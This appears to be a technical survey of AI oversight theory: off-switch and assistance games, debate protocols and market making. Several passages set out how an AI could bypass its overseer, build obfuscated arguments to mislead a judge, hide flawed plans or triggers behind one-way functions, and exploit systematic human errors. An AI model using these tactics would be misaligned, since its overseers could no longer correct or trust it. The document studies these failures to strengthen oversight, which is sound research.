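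Wängberg and colleagues give up perfectly rational choice but formally keep the second assumption, since their human knows U and then sometimes picks the wrong action. But the AI's calculation uses only how often she errs, so it works just as well for a human who errs because she could not follow the plan. Their formula does not specify where the error rates come from or how the AI could learn them.

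Bypassing her in the third row is the right decision only if the AI's figures are right. The AI will bypass her whenever it puts the probability of a good plan above about 55%. If its estimate is 60% but the true probability is 50%, acting is worth 0 and waiting would have been worth 0.25. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident AI will be hard to correct. They add that designers can't solve the problem by making the AI as uncertain as possible, because an underconfident AI would be of little use.

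### Errors that shrink as the stakes grow

*The Off-Switch Game* considers human error. It gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and says it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. It attributes the problem to the toddler's limited capacity to reason, and notes that the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

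The formula they use for error describes a different kind of person, though. Their "noisily rational" human allows a plan with this probability:

P(she allows the plan) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

This is the Bradley–Terry curve again, except that a larger β now means more mistakes. With β = 5, she makes the wrong choice about 12% of the time when the plan is worth +10 or −10. If the stakes are ten times higher, her error rate falls to about two in a billion.

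The formula always gives a probability below one half that the human lets through a plan with negative value, so no value of β can describe the human in the table who lets 70% of bad plans through. In the example, the AI prefers to bypass the human only if her error rate exceeds 40%, so an AI that models humans with this formula will defer to almost anyone. It will also treat her permission for a high-stakes plan as near proof that the plan is good. This can be unsafe because a real overseer's chance of missing a flaw depends on how much reasoning it takes to find, and a catastrophic flaw behind a one-way function is as hard to find as a trivial one.

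Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a more general expression for the incentive. If the AI's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then:

Incentive to wait = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(she overrules the AI)

π(U) is the probability that she allows a plan of value U, and π′ is its slope. The first term is large when the AI is uncertain about the plan's value and her decisions closely follow that value. The second is what the AI would expect to lose if her decisions had nothing to do with the plan's value. For plans she cannot evaluate, her decision does not depend on U, so π′ is zero and only the second term remains. The AI then gains nothing by waiting, however uncertain it is.

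Even a well-meaning AI may drift towards such plans. Suppose it would propose 60 good plans and 40 bad ones. She blocks the 12 bad plans with visible faults and none of the good ones, as in the second row of the table. The AI learns from her vetoes and stops proposing plans with visible faults, as she would want. That leaves 60 good plans and 28 bad ones, all with faults she can't see. Since she now approves everything, waiting and acting are both worth about 3.6 per plan. If she then blocks a single good plan by mistake, the AI would do better to bypass her. An AI trained to win approval would have a more direct reason to find such plans, because it needs only her approval.

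### Cheaper planning for both players

Much of the later work tries to make the game solvable in practice, which mainly means relaxing the third and fourth assumptions.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that because the human has full information, the planner can compute the value to her of each action, given how the AI plans to respond, and then work out what she would do. It therefore doesn't need to search through a million rules for her. In a cooking task with three possible recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to about a tenth of a second.

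The same step removed the requirement that she always choose the best action. She can choose with any probabilities, as long as they depend on the values of her actions. This relaxes her half of the third assumption but not the second assumption, because she still acts on values that the planner has computed exactly, taking the AI's future behaviour into account. In one solution, the human does nothing for a turn to signal that she wants a sandwich, and the AI understands because she would have prepared tomatoes if she had wanted soup.

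In their simulations, a human who taught this way got the right dish more than 90% of the time, even when her choices were noisy. A human who did not teach got it about 70% of the time if she was otherwise rational and about 40% if she was not. The simulated human therefore succeeded much less often when she departed from the optimal joint policy. A small pilot study gave some encouraging signs that real people do teach, but the researchers call it very preliminary.

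*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) avoids long-range joint planning in games where one human action can identify the goal without any loss of reward. In its example, a human and a robot add blocks to a stack of two. One target shape needs two blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top.

Suppose she wants the first shape and the robot initially gives it a probability of 25%. If the robot assumes that she acts as though she were building alone, her placing a block at the side raises this only to 40%, because someone building the second shape would also start at the side half the time. The robot then puts its own block on top, which makes the second shape. It also builds the second shape if she starts on top, so she can't get the first shape whatever she does.

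If the robot expects her to teach, it reasons that she would start at the side only for the first shape and on top only for the second, so it can infer the shape from one block. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a single round of such reasoning gives an optimal solution in these games, and computing it is about as fast as planning with a known goal. They make the third assumption computationally easy to satisfy for this class of games, but they keep the other three: the human knows θ, she is perfectly rational in the limit they consider, and the robot applies Bayes's rule exactly.

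The robot can still go wrong with a human who isn't teaching. If she wants the second shape but starts at the side, as she might half the time, it will confidently place its block for the first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot is at least more responsive to what she does, which gives her more control over the outcome. That is a fair answer for two shapes and two moves, because she could quickly learn what each move signals. It is less convincing for tasks where she would have to simulate the AI's reasoning to know how it will interpret her actions.

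*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an AI who play repeatedly while the human's goals change. It gives efficient algorithms for both players whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists doubt for much the same reasons that they doubt P = NP. If they are right, even machines cannot meet the third assumption in general.

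Their AI doesn't need the fourth assumption either, because it learns by trial and error and never computes exact probabilities for θ. But it observes the true reward after every round. If that reward came from the human's judgement, a hidden flaw would corrupt the reward just as it corrupts a reward model. The first two assumptions remain, because the human knows her goal in each round, can compute the reward of every pair of actions and runs her own optimisation algorithm.

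*AssistanceZero* is the most practical of these efforts. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an AI to help people build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible target houses. They fixed a model of human behaviour and trained the AI to work well with it, rather than solving for an optimal pair of policies. The human model combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people. The AI used a neural network to predict the target house and the human's next actions, instead of updating exactly. They therefore gave up both the third and fourth assumptions.

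With the simulated human, the AI built about 26% of the house and cut the human's actions from 245 to 179. In a study with real people, it also significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an AI trained to imitate a human assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. These results are good evidence that assistance games can work without optimal joint play or exact updating.

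It provides much less evidence about the second assumption. Participants saw the target house as a transparent blueprint laid over the game, and every block either matched it or didn't. In one episode, the AI built the walls too high, the human broke one of the extra blocks, and the AI removed the rest. Her correction was informative because she could see the mistake immediately.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a coding assistant's goal could be to pass a set of test cases, some of them hidden from the user. The AI would then have a reason to look for bugs she does not notice, but only bugs the tests can catch. A program that fails on just one input would probably pass them all.

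### When the AI knows more about the plan

A few papers deal directly with a human who cannot tell what a plan is worth. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, keep her perfectly rational but let each player see only part of the situation. In their example, she wants to delete some files and knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI knows whether the code it has obtained is in the legacy or the modern format. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

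| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. An AI that fully shares her goals therefore acts without asking a perfectly rational human half the time.

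This is a problem of missing evidence, and communication can solve it. Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI can pass on everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to her. Giving her more, but not all, of the information sometimes makes the AI defer less. Missing reasoning is a different problem, because an overseer who has read all the code already has everything the AI could show her about the program. By the theorem, the AI could then always defer to her, but only because a perfectly rational player in this model draws every conclusion that follows from what she sees. Representing a bounded overseer would require treating the conclusion "there is a flaw" as a separate observation that only the AI has made.

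The model in Tong (2026), *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, can be read this way. It separates the human's goals, θ, from the quality of the plan, ω, which only the AI knows. For example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. The plan is worth 430 to the human supervisor if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is about to give way. The robot's sensors show that the bracket is failing. The supervisor can't see this and thinks there is a 30% chance of a failing bracket, so she values the plan at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49.

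The human knows exactly what she wants, but she would still let the plan go ahead if the robot asked her. Asking carries a penalty of 100 in this example, so the robot does not ask, and the shelf collapses. Tong's remedy is for both to understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. She then knows to stop the plan if the robot asks, even if she knows nothing about brackets.

Tong thus drops the second assumption, and the remedy requires very little of the human. A coding AI that had found the bad input could warn its overseer in the same way, without her having to follow the proof. However, she would be relying on the AI to share her goals and to have found the flaw. If she is overseeing the AI because she doubts either, the lack of a warning should not reassure her.

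Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, also drop the assumption that she can evaluate any proposal, and they build the difficulty into her response. The further a proposal is from the current state of the work, the harder it is to check. In their simulations she accepts it with this probability:

P(she accepts) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ(V − ρd²)))

V is how much better the proposal is than the current state, d is its distance from that state, ρ is the effort of checking, and κ measures how decisively the human responds. With κ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, she accepts a proposal with V = 1 with probability 62% at d = 1 but only 27% at d = 2. An AI that accounts for this will break a large change into smaller ones, and it can also learn from her refusals how much she can check.

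In a simulated task where checking took a lot of effort, an AI that used this model to plan two steps ahead led users to their preferred result 51.5% of the time, compared with 21.5% for an AI that used the same model but looked only one step ahead. The advantage disappeared when checking took little effort. The study had no human participants. It also still relied on the fourth assumption, because the AI tracked its beliefs about the user exactly, on a small grid of possibilities.

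In this model, difficulty always makes the human more likely to refuse. She accepts a harmful proposal worth −1 with probability 18% at distance 1 and 5% at distance 2. The overseer who approved the flawed program made the opposite mistake by taking her failure to find anything wrong as a good sign. The formula describes someone cautious about what she has not checked, and much of the off-switch guarantee would still hold for such a person.

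In the original example, suppose she blocks every plan she cannot verify, which stops all the bad plans but also a fraction g of the good ones. Waiting is then worth 6 × (1 − g), which is more than the 2 from acting as long as she blocks fewer than two-thirds of the good plans. She can therefore be far from omniscient and the AI will still defer to her. But how many good plans she can block before it stops deferring depends on how good its plans are, or how good it believes them to be. If it thinks that 95% of them are good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 × (1 − g), so it will defer only if she blocks fewer than about 5% of the good ones. A very capable AI's plans are likely to be the hardest for her to verify, so she would have to block them most often.

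## Debate: a limited judge between two capable AIs

An overseer who blocks every plan she cannot verify rejects many good plans from a capable AI. Debate helps her verify plans. Developers train a second, equally capable AI to look for flaws in the first one's work, and the overseer only has to judge whether the flaws are real.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game between two AIs, usually called Alice and Bob. Both see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and developers can train a model to play it against copies of itself, as AlphaZero learned Go.

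"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge never sees a full comparison of the two places, but if both sides play well, the line of argument they follow is the one that matters.

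Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The program with one bad input shows why this is plausible. If Alice says the program is clean and Bob knows the bad input, he can name it and the judge can check it with one test. Without Bob, she would have to search 1.1 trillion inputs.

### The judge's share of the work

The formal case for debate comes from complexity theory. Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in the class PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge under whom optimal play leads to the right answer. A polynomial-time judge's working time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve when its memory is limited in the same way but its running time is not. Examples include perfect play in board games with a limit on the number of moves, and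 simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps. Optimal play means each debater always makes the best available move, taking every possible reply into account.

The proof starts with a judge working alone, who can answer questions that take polynomial time. With one adviser, the judge can also settle whether some x passes a quick check, because the adviser can supply x. These questions form the class NP, which includes the round-trip problem. With two opponents, the judge can settle whether there is an x that no y defeats, because Alice supplies x and Bob supplies a y that defeats it, if one exists. Each further turn adds another such layer, and PSPACE is exactly the set of problems that can be expressed with polynomially many layers.

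Suppose two AIs, Alice and Bob, debate how many of a program's 2^40 inputs make it misbehave. Alice gives a total and a count for each half of the inputs, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the counts must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in two, and so on. After 40 splits they disagree about a single input, so the judge needs only 40 additions and one run of the program. (Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers.) Bob, however, must know which count is wrong at each split, and if he has no better way to analyse the program, this would take up to 1.1 trillion tests.

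Debate explicitly assumes a bounded judge and logically omniscient debaters. Irving and colleagues give the debaters unlimited computing power in their theorem, but they call the result an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

In a later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) show that the judge can do much less work than the debaters. They count the bits of the input and transcript that the judge has to read, which they call debate query complexity. If a logic circuit with s gates can answer the question, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the address of a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the address, the gate's output and its two inputs.

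If running the program on one input takes 1,000 gates, a circuit that tries all 2^40 inputs has about 10^15 gates, and the judge reads 53 bits. With 80-bit inputs, the judge would read 93 bits, but Alice would have to fill in about 10^27 gates.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits to settle any question whose answer depends on all n bits of the input. Their main theorem is that the questions a judge can settle by reading some fixed multiple of log n bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a fixed hint for each input length. For an input of a million bits, they say the judge needs to read only around 20. That is the minimum, and their formula gives 43 if the circuit has n² gates. Since the judge reads so little in either case, the main constraint on debate is what the debaters can work out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave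 debaters with limited computing power as an open problem.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics problems, with people as both debaters and judges. They found ways to deal with several dishonest tactics, such as making an ambiguous statement and later choosing whichever meaning is convenient. For this tactic, their remedy with AI debaters is to save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement, so that the opponent can question the copy about what it meant.

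Researchers testing debate found no remedy for obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew contained a flaw but neither could find it.

They use RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, to illustrate the problem. A fast test can show that the number is not prime, but it doesn't find the factors. To deny this result, a dishonest debater picks a number X and claims separately that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false. But to know reliably which one to attack, it would have to factor the number, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that.

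The same thing can happen with the program. Suppose Bob can tell from the code that exactly one input sets off the misbehaviour, but a one-way function hides which one. Alice claims that there is no bad input in the lower half of the range and none in the upper half. Bob has to guess which claim to challenge, and Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 40 guesses, his chance of having reached the bad input is 1 in 1.1 trillion, so the debate helps the judge no more than testing one random input would.

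If Alice knows the input because she designed the trigger, Bob may be able to learn it from her. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activations, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not always easy to refute. This doesn't help if neither debater knows the input.

Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for defending a false statement F. The debater picks a statement A that seems about 50% likely and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. The debater then defends each in the same way, with a new statement in place of A. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, exactly one of which is false, so checking one at random finds it about 0.1% of the time.

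The judge can't reject all long arguments, because honest debaters need them too. An expert may know an answer through concepts and experience that a layperson lacks, and the argument in lay terms may be much longer than the expert's own reasoning. Some honest arguments in the physics debates had about 30 statements with less than half of the argument written out, and many of those statements could each have invalidated the conclusion if wrong. Whether a long argument is honest or obfuscated, one debater says that a flaw is unlikely, the other says that there is probably one somewhere, and nearly every step the judge checks is correct.

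Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest side could explain that factoring is hard, so failing to find a factor means little. They worried more about the physics arguments, where the honest side could point to nothing similar. They concluded that if the honest debater is bounded, the judge can trust only what that debater has the resources to verify. In complexity terms, the guarantee falls from PSPACE to a much smaller class, MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can also toss coins.

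### Writing the whole argument out

One repair is to require the complete argument in advance. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, start from tasks that are too long for a person to check but consist of steps a person could check. Their example is a legal contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions.

A human-judgement oracle represents the person. In complexity theory, an oracle is a black box that answers a question in one step. Here it answers simple questions about single steps with the judgement a person would give. The judge consults the oracle by asking a real person, while the debaters predict what the person would say, which they have learned to do from training data.

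In its simplest form the protocol has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step of the argument, including her prediction of each human judgement.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, with at most one question to a person.

The honest side needs only slightly more computation than it takes to carry out the argument once, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Obfuscation fails because Bob can read every step and recognise a bad one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras extend the result to human judgements that vary at random. Alice must then state the probability of each answer, and the judge can test her figure by asking the same question repeatedly.

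Under this protocol, the judge and Bob have little work to do, but Alice has to produce the full argument. For the program, this could be a log of all 1.1 trillion tests. That is feasible, but she could never finish the log if the inputs were 80 bits long. A short proof that the program is clean would also work, but Alice might not have one.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why writing out the full argument can take too much computation even for an AI that finds the problem easy. In training, the AI may have learned shortcuts that no person can check. Suppose Alice's reasoning takes a million steps, and each step takes another million to justify to a person. The full argument has a trillion steps. Alice would need only two million if she wrote out her own million steps, let Bob pick one, and justified only that one.

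But Bob can no longer check every step, because some of Alice's steps may be claims that neither of them can settle, such as "this number has no factor in this range". If exactly one of these claims is false, Bob doesn't know which to pick, and the problem of obfuscated arguments returns. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers letting Bob test Alice with a similar question to which he has planted the answer. He could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the result. If the copy says it has none, Bob has shown that Alice makes such claims without knowing whether they are true. This does not work in general, because for some problems based on cryptographic hash functions, planting an answer is as hard as finding one.

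### Putting probabilities on the steps

Bob may not know which claim is false, but he can say how likely each one is to be false. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) build a protocol on this idea in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. They first published the paper in 2025, and in July 2026 they corrected an error in the main theorem that came from their definition of stability.

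Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that sub-claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge. At each level, Alice gains if she correctly predicted the direction of Bob's error and loses if she did not. Her gain depends on the size of the error. She also receives an initial reward that depends on how closely Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

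In the hidden trigger example, Bob does not need to know where the flaw is. He knows that the program is not clean, so Alice gains nothing at the start by saying that it is. He gives a 50% chance that the lower half of the range is clean and the same for the upper half. Alice knows no more than he does, so on average she gains nothing by saying that either figure is too high or too low. If they keep splitting until one input is left, Bob will put the chance that it is the bad one at 1 in 1.1 trillion. The judge will almost certainly find that input clean, but Alice will gain hardly anything because Bob's estimate was so nearly right.

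An honest Alice must also be able to win. If Bob denies something true, she follows his error down through the levels. Eventually he must contradict either himself or the person who judges the last sub-claim, and the rewards grow at each level so that her gain there outweighs her earlier losses. But if Bob can spread a large error over many sub-claims, each one gives her only a small error to follow. Suppose her conclusion depends on 100 sub-claims, all of them true. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. He is then completely wrong about the conclusion, but only one percentage point off on each sub-claim.

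Stability rules this out. In the corrected definition, a decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. This bound must hold however the errors are correlated. For the 100 sub-claims, ρ is 100. The corrected definition uses the overall probability for each sub-claim, where the original used conditional probabilities.

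The protocol requires an honest Alice to know the correct answer to every sub-claim that might come up and to have a stable way of splitting the question. Bob's probabilities only have to be good enough that she cannot tell them from the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such a Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice, but their bound grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each level. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten.

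The proof also uses an omniscient reasoner to construct Bob, by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could run this procedure, because finding the true answers would take exponential computation. They have shown that a suitable Bob exists, but ordinary training would have to find him.

Bob's strategy also has to be tailored to Alice's. The result concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. For each dishonest strategy Alice could use, Bob has a strategy that beats it on average over many questions, but he may lose on particular ones.

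Barnes was impressed by the formal work when the first version came out, but she did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions down. She had always seen the problem as how to tell long honest arguments apart from obfuscated ones. A judge can already avoid being misled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but it then loses the honest ones among them. Prover-estimator debate still has a limitation of this kind, because an honest Alice loses if she has only unstable arguments.

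The program supports her objection. Suppose it is clean and Alice says so. Her natural argument is that the lower and upper halves of the range are both clean. Both claims have to be true, so ρ is 2 at each of 40 levels. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice a payoff of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. Here that is about 1 in 2 trillion, so in training an Alice who tells the truth would be almost indistinguishable from one who earns nothing.

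Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation and say the protocol errs on the side of safety. They suggest developers might require machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims, where the proof usually depends on every step, and keep debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Barnes also acknowledges that honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. No one yet knows how often such evidence exists for the questions people will want to ask.

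### Arguments that survive some mistakes

If stability is needed anyway, a simpler protocol can do the same job. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes one. In its example, an AI has written a social science paper, and Alice defends one of the paper's modelling assumptions. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. There are 99 such papers, and Alice says that 66 of them meet both conditions.

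Bob picks one of Alice's 66 claims at random and challenges it, rather than reading all 99 papers. If Alice's conclusion is false, at most 49 papers really support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are lies. His chance of picking a lie is therefore at least 17 in 66, or about 1 in 4. Li and colleagues say the argument has a sensitivity of ρ = 4.

Had Alice said that only 50 papers supported her, a single lie could have changed the result, and Bob might have had to check all 50. The protocol lets him object that an argument is too sensitive, and if he is right, Alice loses at once. These are the figures for several arguments with 99 sub-claims, where the last column assumes that the debate goes through three levels of the same kind:

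| Alice's argument | Lies needed to change the result | Chance that one check finds a lie | Sensitivity ρ | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, all 99 true | 50 | 51% | 2.0 | 8 |
| Majority vote, 66 true | 17 | 26% | 3.9 | 59 |
| Majority vote, 60 true | 11 | 18% | 5.5 | 162 |
| Majority vote, 50 true | 1 | 2% | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99 must be true | 1 | 1% | 99 | 970,299 |

Papers cite other papers, so Alice may have to defend the one Bob chose by splitting it into 99 further sub-claims, and then repeat this at the next level. After three levels there are 99³ = 970,299 simple questions. With ρ = 4 at each level, Bob's chance of ending on a lie is at least 1 in 4³ = 64. About 190 runs of the debate, with one human judgement each, would give a 95% chance of catching a lying Alice. The number of runs needed still grows exponentially with the number of levels. At ten levels, Bob's chance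 could be as low as 1 in 4^10, or about one in a million, though there would be 99^10, or about 9 × 10^19, simple questions.

For arguments other than majority votes, Bob finds his probabilities by solving a linear program. He gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ ≥ 0 so that any set of errors that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights with the smallest possible sum, ρ, and picks sub-claim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false sub-claims are such a set, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. In the majority vote, each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17. Computer scientists already knew ρ as fractional block sensitivity, and it is equivalent to the corrected definition of stability in prover-estimator debate.

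Bob therefore only has to understand how the argument fits together, and doesn't need to know whether any sub-claim is true. An honest Alice still has to know the answers and find a decomposition with low sensitivity. If she does, she wins whatever Bob tries, but if her answer is wrong, an honest Bob wins with high probability over enough runs, whatever she tries. So for every individual question, honesty is a dominant strategy (the best one against any opponent). Bob no longer has to adapt to a particular Alice, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable.

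They also prove that this is close to the best possible. If every level has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the questions at the bottom are different, then any procedure that treats human judgement as a black box and is right with probability 1 − ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d answers from the oracle. For 95% reliability in the three-level example, that is at least 58 answers. The bound holds even if Bob is honest and can see the whole argument. It counts the answers Bob predicts as well as those a person gives, so shifting work from the person to Bob does not avoid it.

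The reason is that a black box's answer to a question could be anything until someone asks it. If a procedure asks too few questions, there is some set of answers that it will probably miss and that would reverse its conclusion. The answers it does see can't rule this out. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires no longer treating human judgement as a black box. Some classical results on interactive proofs go further by using the code of the computation they check, but nobody can read the code of a person's judgement, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that those methods will carry over. They leave open whether some weaker assumption about people would help.

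Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that developers can count on having two equally capable AIs, one of them truthful, so the method in *How to Avoid Debate* uses a single untrusted AI. It works under either of two assumptions. The first is that the computation is robust, meaning that its result survives a small fraction of wrong answers. The second is that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, a form that a standard conversion can give to a database. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false set of answers differs from the true one almost everywhere. The judge can then verify the whole computation with a single question to the oracle, as long as a cheating AI has only feasible computing power. Chen and colleagues see the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn,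 but they do not show that human judgement is such an oracle.

None of this lets an honest AI show efficiently that a program has no bad input. That claim fails if even one input is bad, so the argument for it is as sensitive as an argument can be. The claim that the program behaves well on most inputs would be much easier to defend, but the overseer could already have checked that with random tests. In the original form of debate, Bob could name the bad input if he knew it. The protocol of Li and colleagues does not use Bob's knowledge of the sub-claims, and they ask whether a better protocol could.

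### What the judge must still get right

The protocols that rely on human judgement all assume that the human-judgement oracle is right about simple questions, or at least right on average when its answers vary. This assumption is much weaker than logical omniscience. In epistemic logic terms, the judge has to apply axiom K only once, to a single step, rather than without limit. But the proofs work only if the assumption holds for every step the debaters might choose.

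Random mistakes are manageable. Suppose people misjudge 1% of the final questions in the three-level example. An honest Alice would then have an 85% chance of losing at least once in 190 runs, so the judge could no longer reject her answer after a single loss. But she would lose only 1% of runs on average, while a lying Alice would lose at least 2.5%. Several hundred more runs would usually be enough to tell them apart.

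Systematic mistakes are much worse because Alice can deliberately exploit them. She needs only 17 lies to change a majority vote of 99 papers. If she can find 17 papers with a statistical error that people regularly overlook, Bob's random checks will reach those papers as often as the theorem guarantees, but the judge will approve them every time, and more runs won't help. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol doesn't solve the problem of systematic human error.

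Irving and colleagues raised similar worries in the original proposal. People tend to accept an argument when they already believe its conclusion, and a question can be simple in form but still hard to judge. In one of their examples, a debate about a proof thousands of pages long comes down to whether a statement about "the free functor from Set to Group" follows from three others. A judge who knows no category theory might see that it does, but might also miss a hidden flaw in an inference of this kind. Irving and colleagues regard whether people judge well enough as an empirical question that experiments with trained debaters can address.

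The debaters and the judge must also agree on how the answers to the sub-claims combine. Li and colleagues assume a simple rule that everyone accepts at the start and that gives the right conclusion whenever the sub-claims have the right answers. In practice, the debaters may dispute the rule itself. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could make claims that were each true but misleading together. They responded by letting the debaters argue about whether the claims supported the answer, so the judge must also get the rule right.

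Suppose 66 of the 99 papers analyse their data correctly and support Alice's assumption, but all of them use the same unrepresentative sample. Every sub-claim she makes is true and her argument is not too sensitive, so she wins, even though the assumption may be false. Bob can object only to the sensitivity or to a particular paper. The judge might have rejected the majority rule if she had thought of this case, but she accepted the rule before the debate without working out everything it implied.

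## Markets: prices that stand for what people would conclude

The verdict in a debate depends on which arguments the debaters make, so it can miss one that would have changed the judge's mind. Some researchers therefore try to estimate what the judge would think after hearing every relevant argument. They borrow from prediction markets, where people trade tickets that pay a dollar if a statement turns out to be true. A price of 70 cents suggests that traders collectively consider the statement about 70% likely.

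### A predictor and an adversary

In *AI safety via market making* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposes training two models, a predictor and an adversary. For a yes-or-no question, the training goes as follows:

1. The predictor states the probability that the human will answer yes at the end.
2. The adversary writes an argument that will move this prediction as far as possible, in either direction.
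3. The predictor reads the argument and states a new probability. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the predictions stop changing.
4. The human reads all the arguments and gives her own final probability.
5. The predictor does better the closer its predictions came to her answer. The adversary does better the further each argument moved the next prediction.

The developers then discard the adversary and use the predictor to answer questions.

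Suppose the question is whether the program with one bad input is clean. Early in training, the predictor gives a probability of 80%. When the adversary names the bad input, the predictor predicts that the human will test it and lowers the probability to almost zero. Over many programs, the predictor learns to recognise those in which the adversary will find a flaw and gives them a low probability from the start, so that nothing the adversary could say would change its prediction.

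Hubinger compares the adversary to a trader who can change the probability of the event she is betting on. If the price is p and she can raise the probability to r, she buys "yes" tickets and expects to gain (r − p)/p per dollar. If she can lower it to r, she buys "no" tickets and expects to gain (p − r)/(1 − p) per dollar. At a price of 80 cents, she earns $4 per dollar bet if she has an argument that lowers the probability to zero. For the price to remain stable while she can trade, it must already account for every argument she could make.

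The strongest case for the method is that the adversary can argue for any position at any step, while a debate covers the best arguments for two positions. Lying should not benefit an adversary in the long run, because whoever exposes the lie moves the prediction back and earns a reward. To make lies easier to expose, Hubinger borrows saved copies from debate, so that each adversary can question and inspect the one before it. The predictor can also handle open-ended questions by giving a probability for each answer the human might write.

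The adversary must be short-sighted, optimizing only for its next move. Katja Grace had earlier suggested paying a liar whenever her information changed the buyer's mind, but Paul Christiano eventually rejected the idea because the liar could earn more by splitting her information into tiny pieces. Hubinger thinks requiring short-sightedness is an advantage, since it may be easier to check that a model does not plan ahead at all than how far ahead it plans. The post reports no experiments, but *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) tried a version with language models.

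### What a stable price takes for granted

The stable price matches the view the human would hold after hearing every relevant argument only if the adversary can find all of those arguments. When an argument rests on a computation, this requires logical omniscience. If a one-way function hides the bad input, the adversary may never find it, and the price will settle at a value that doesn't reflect it.

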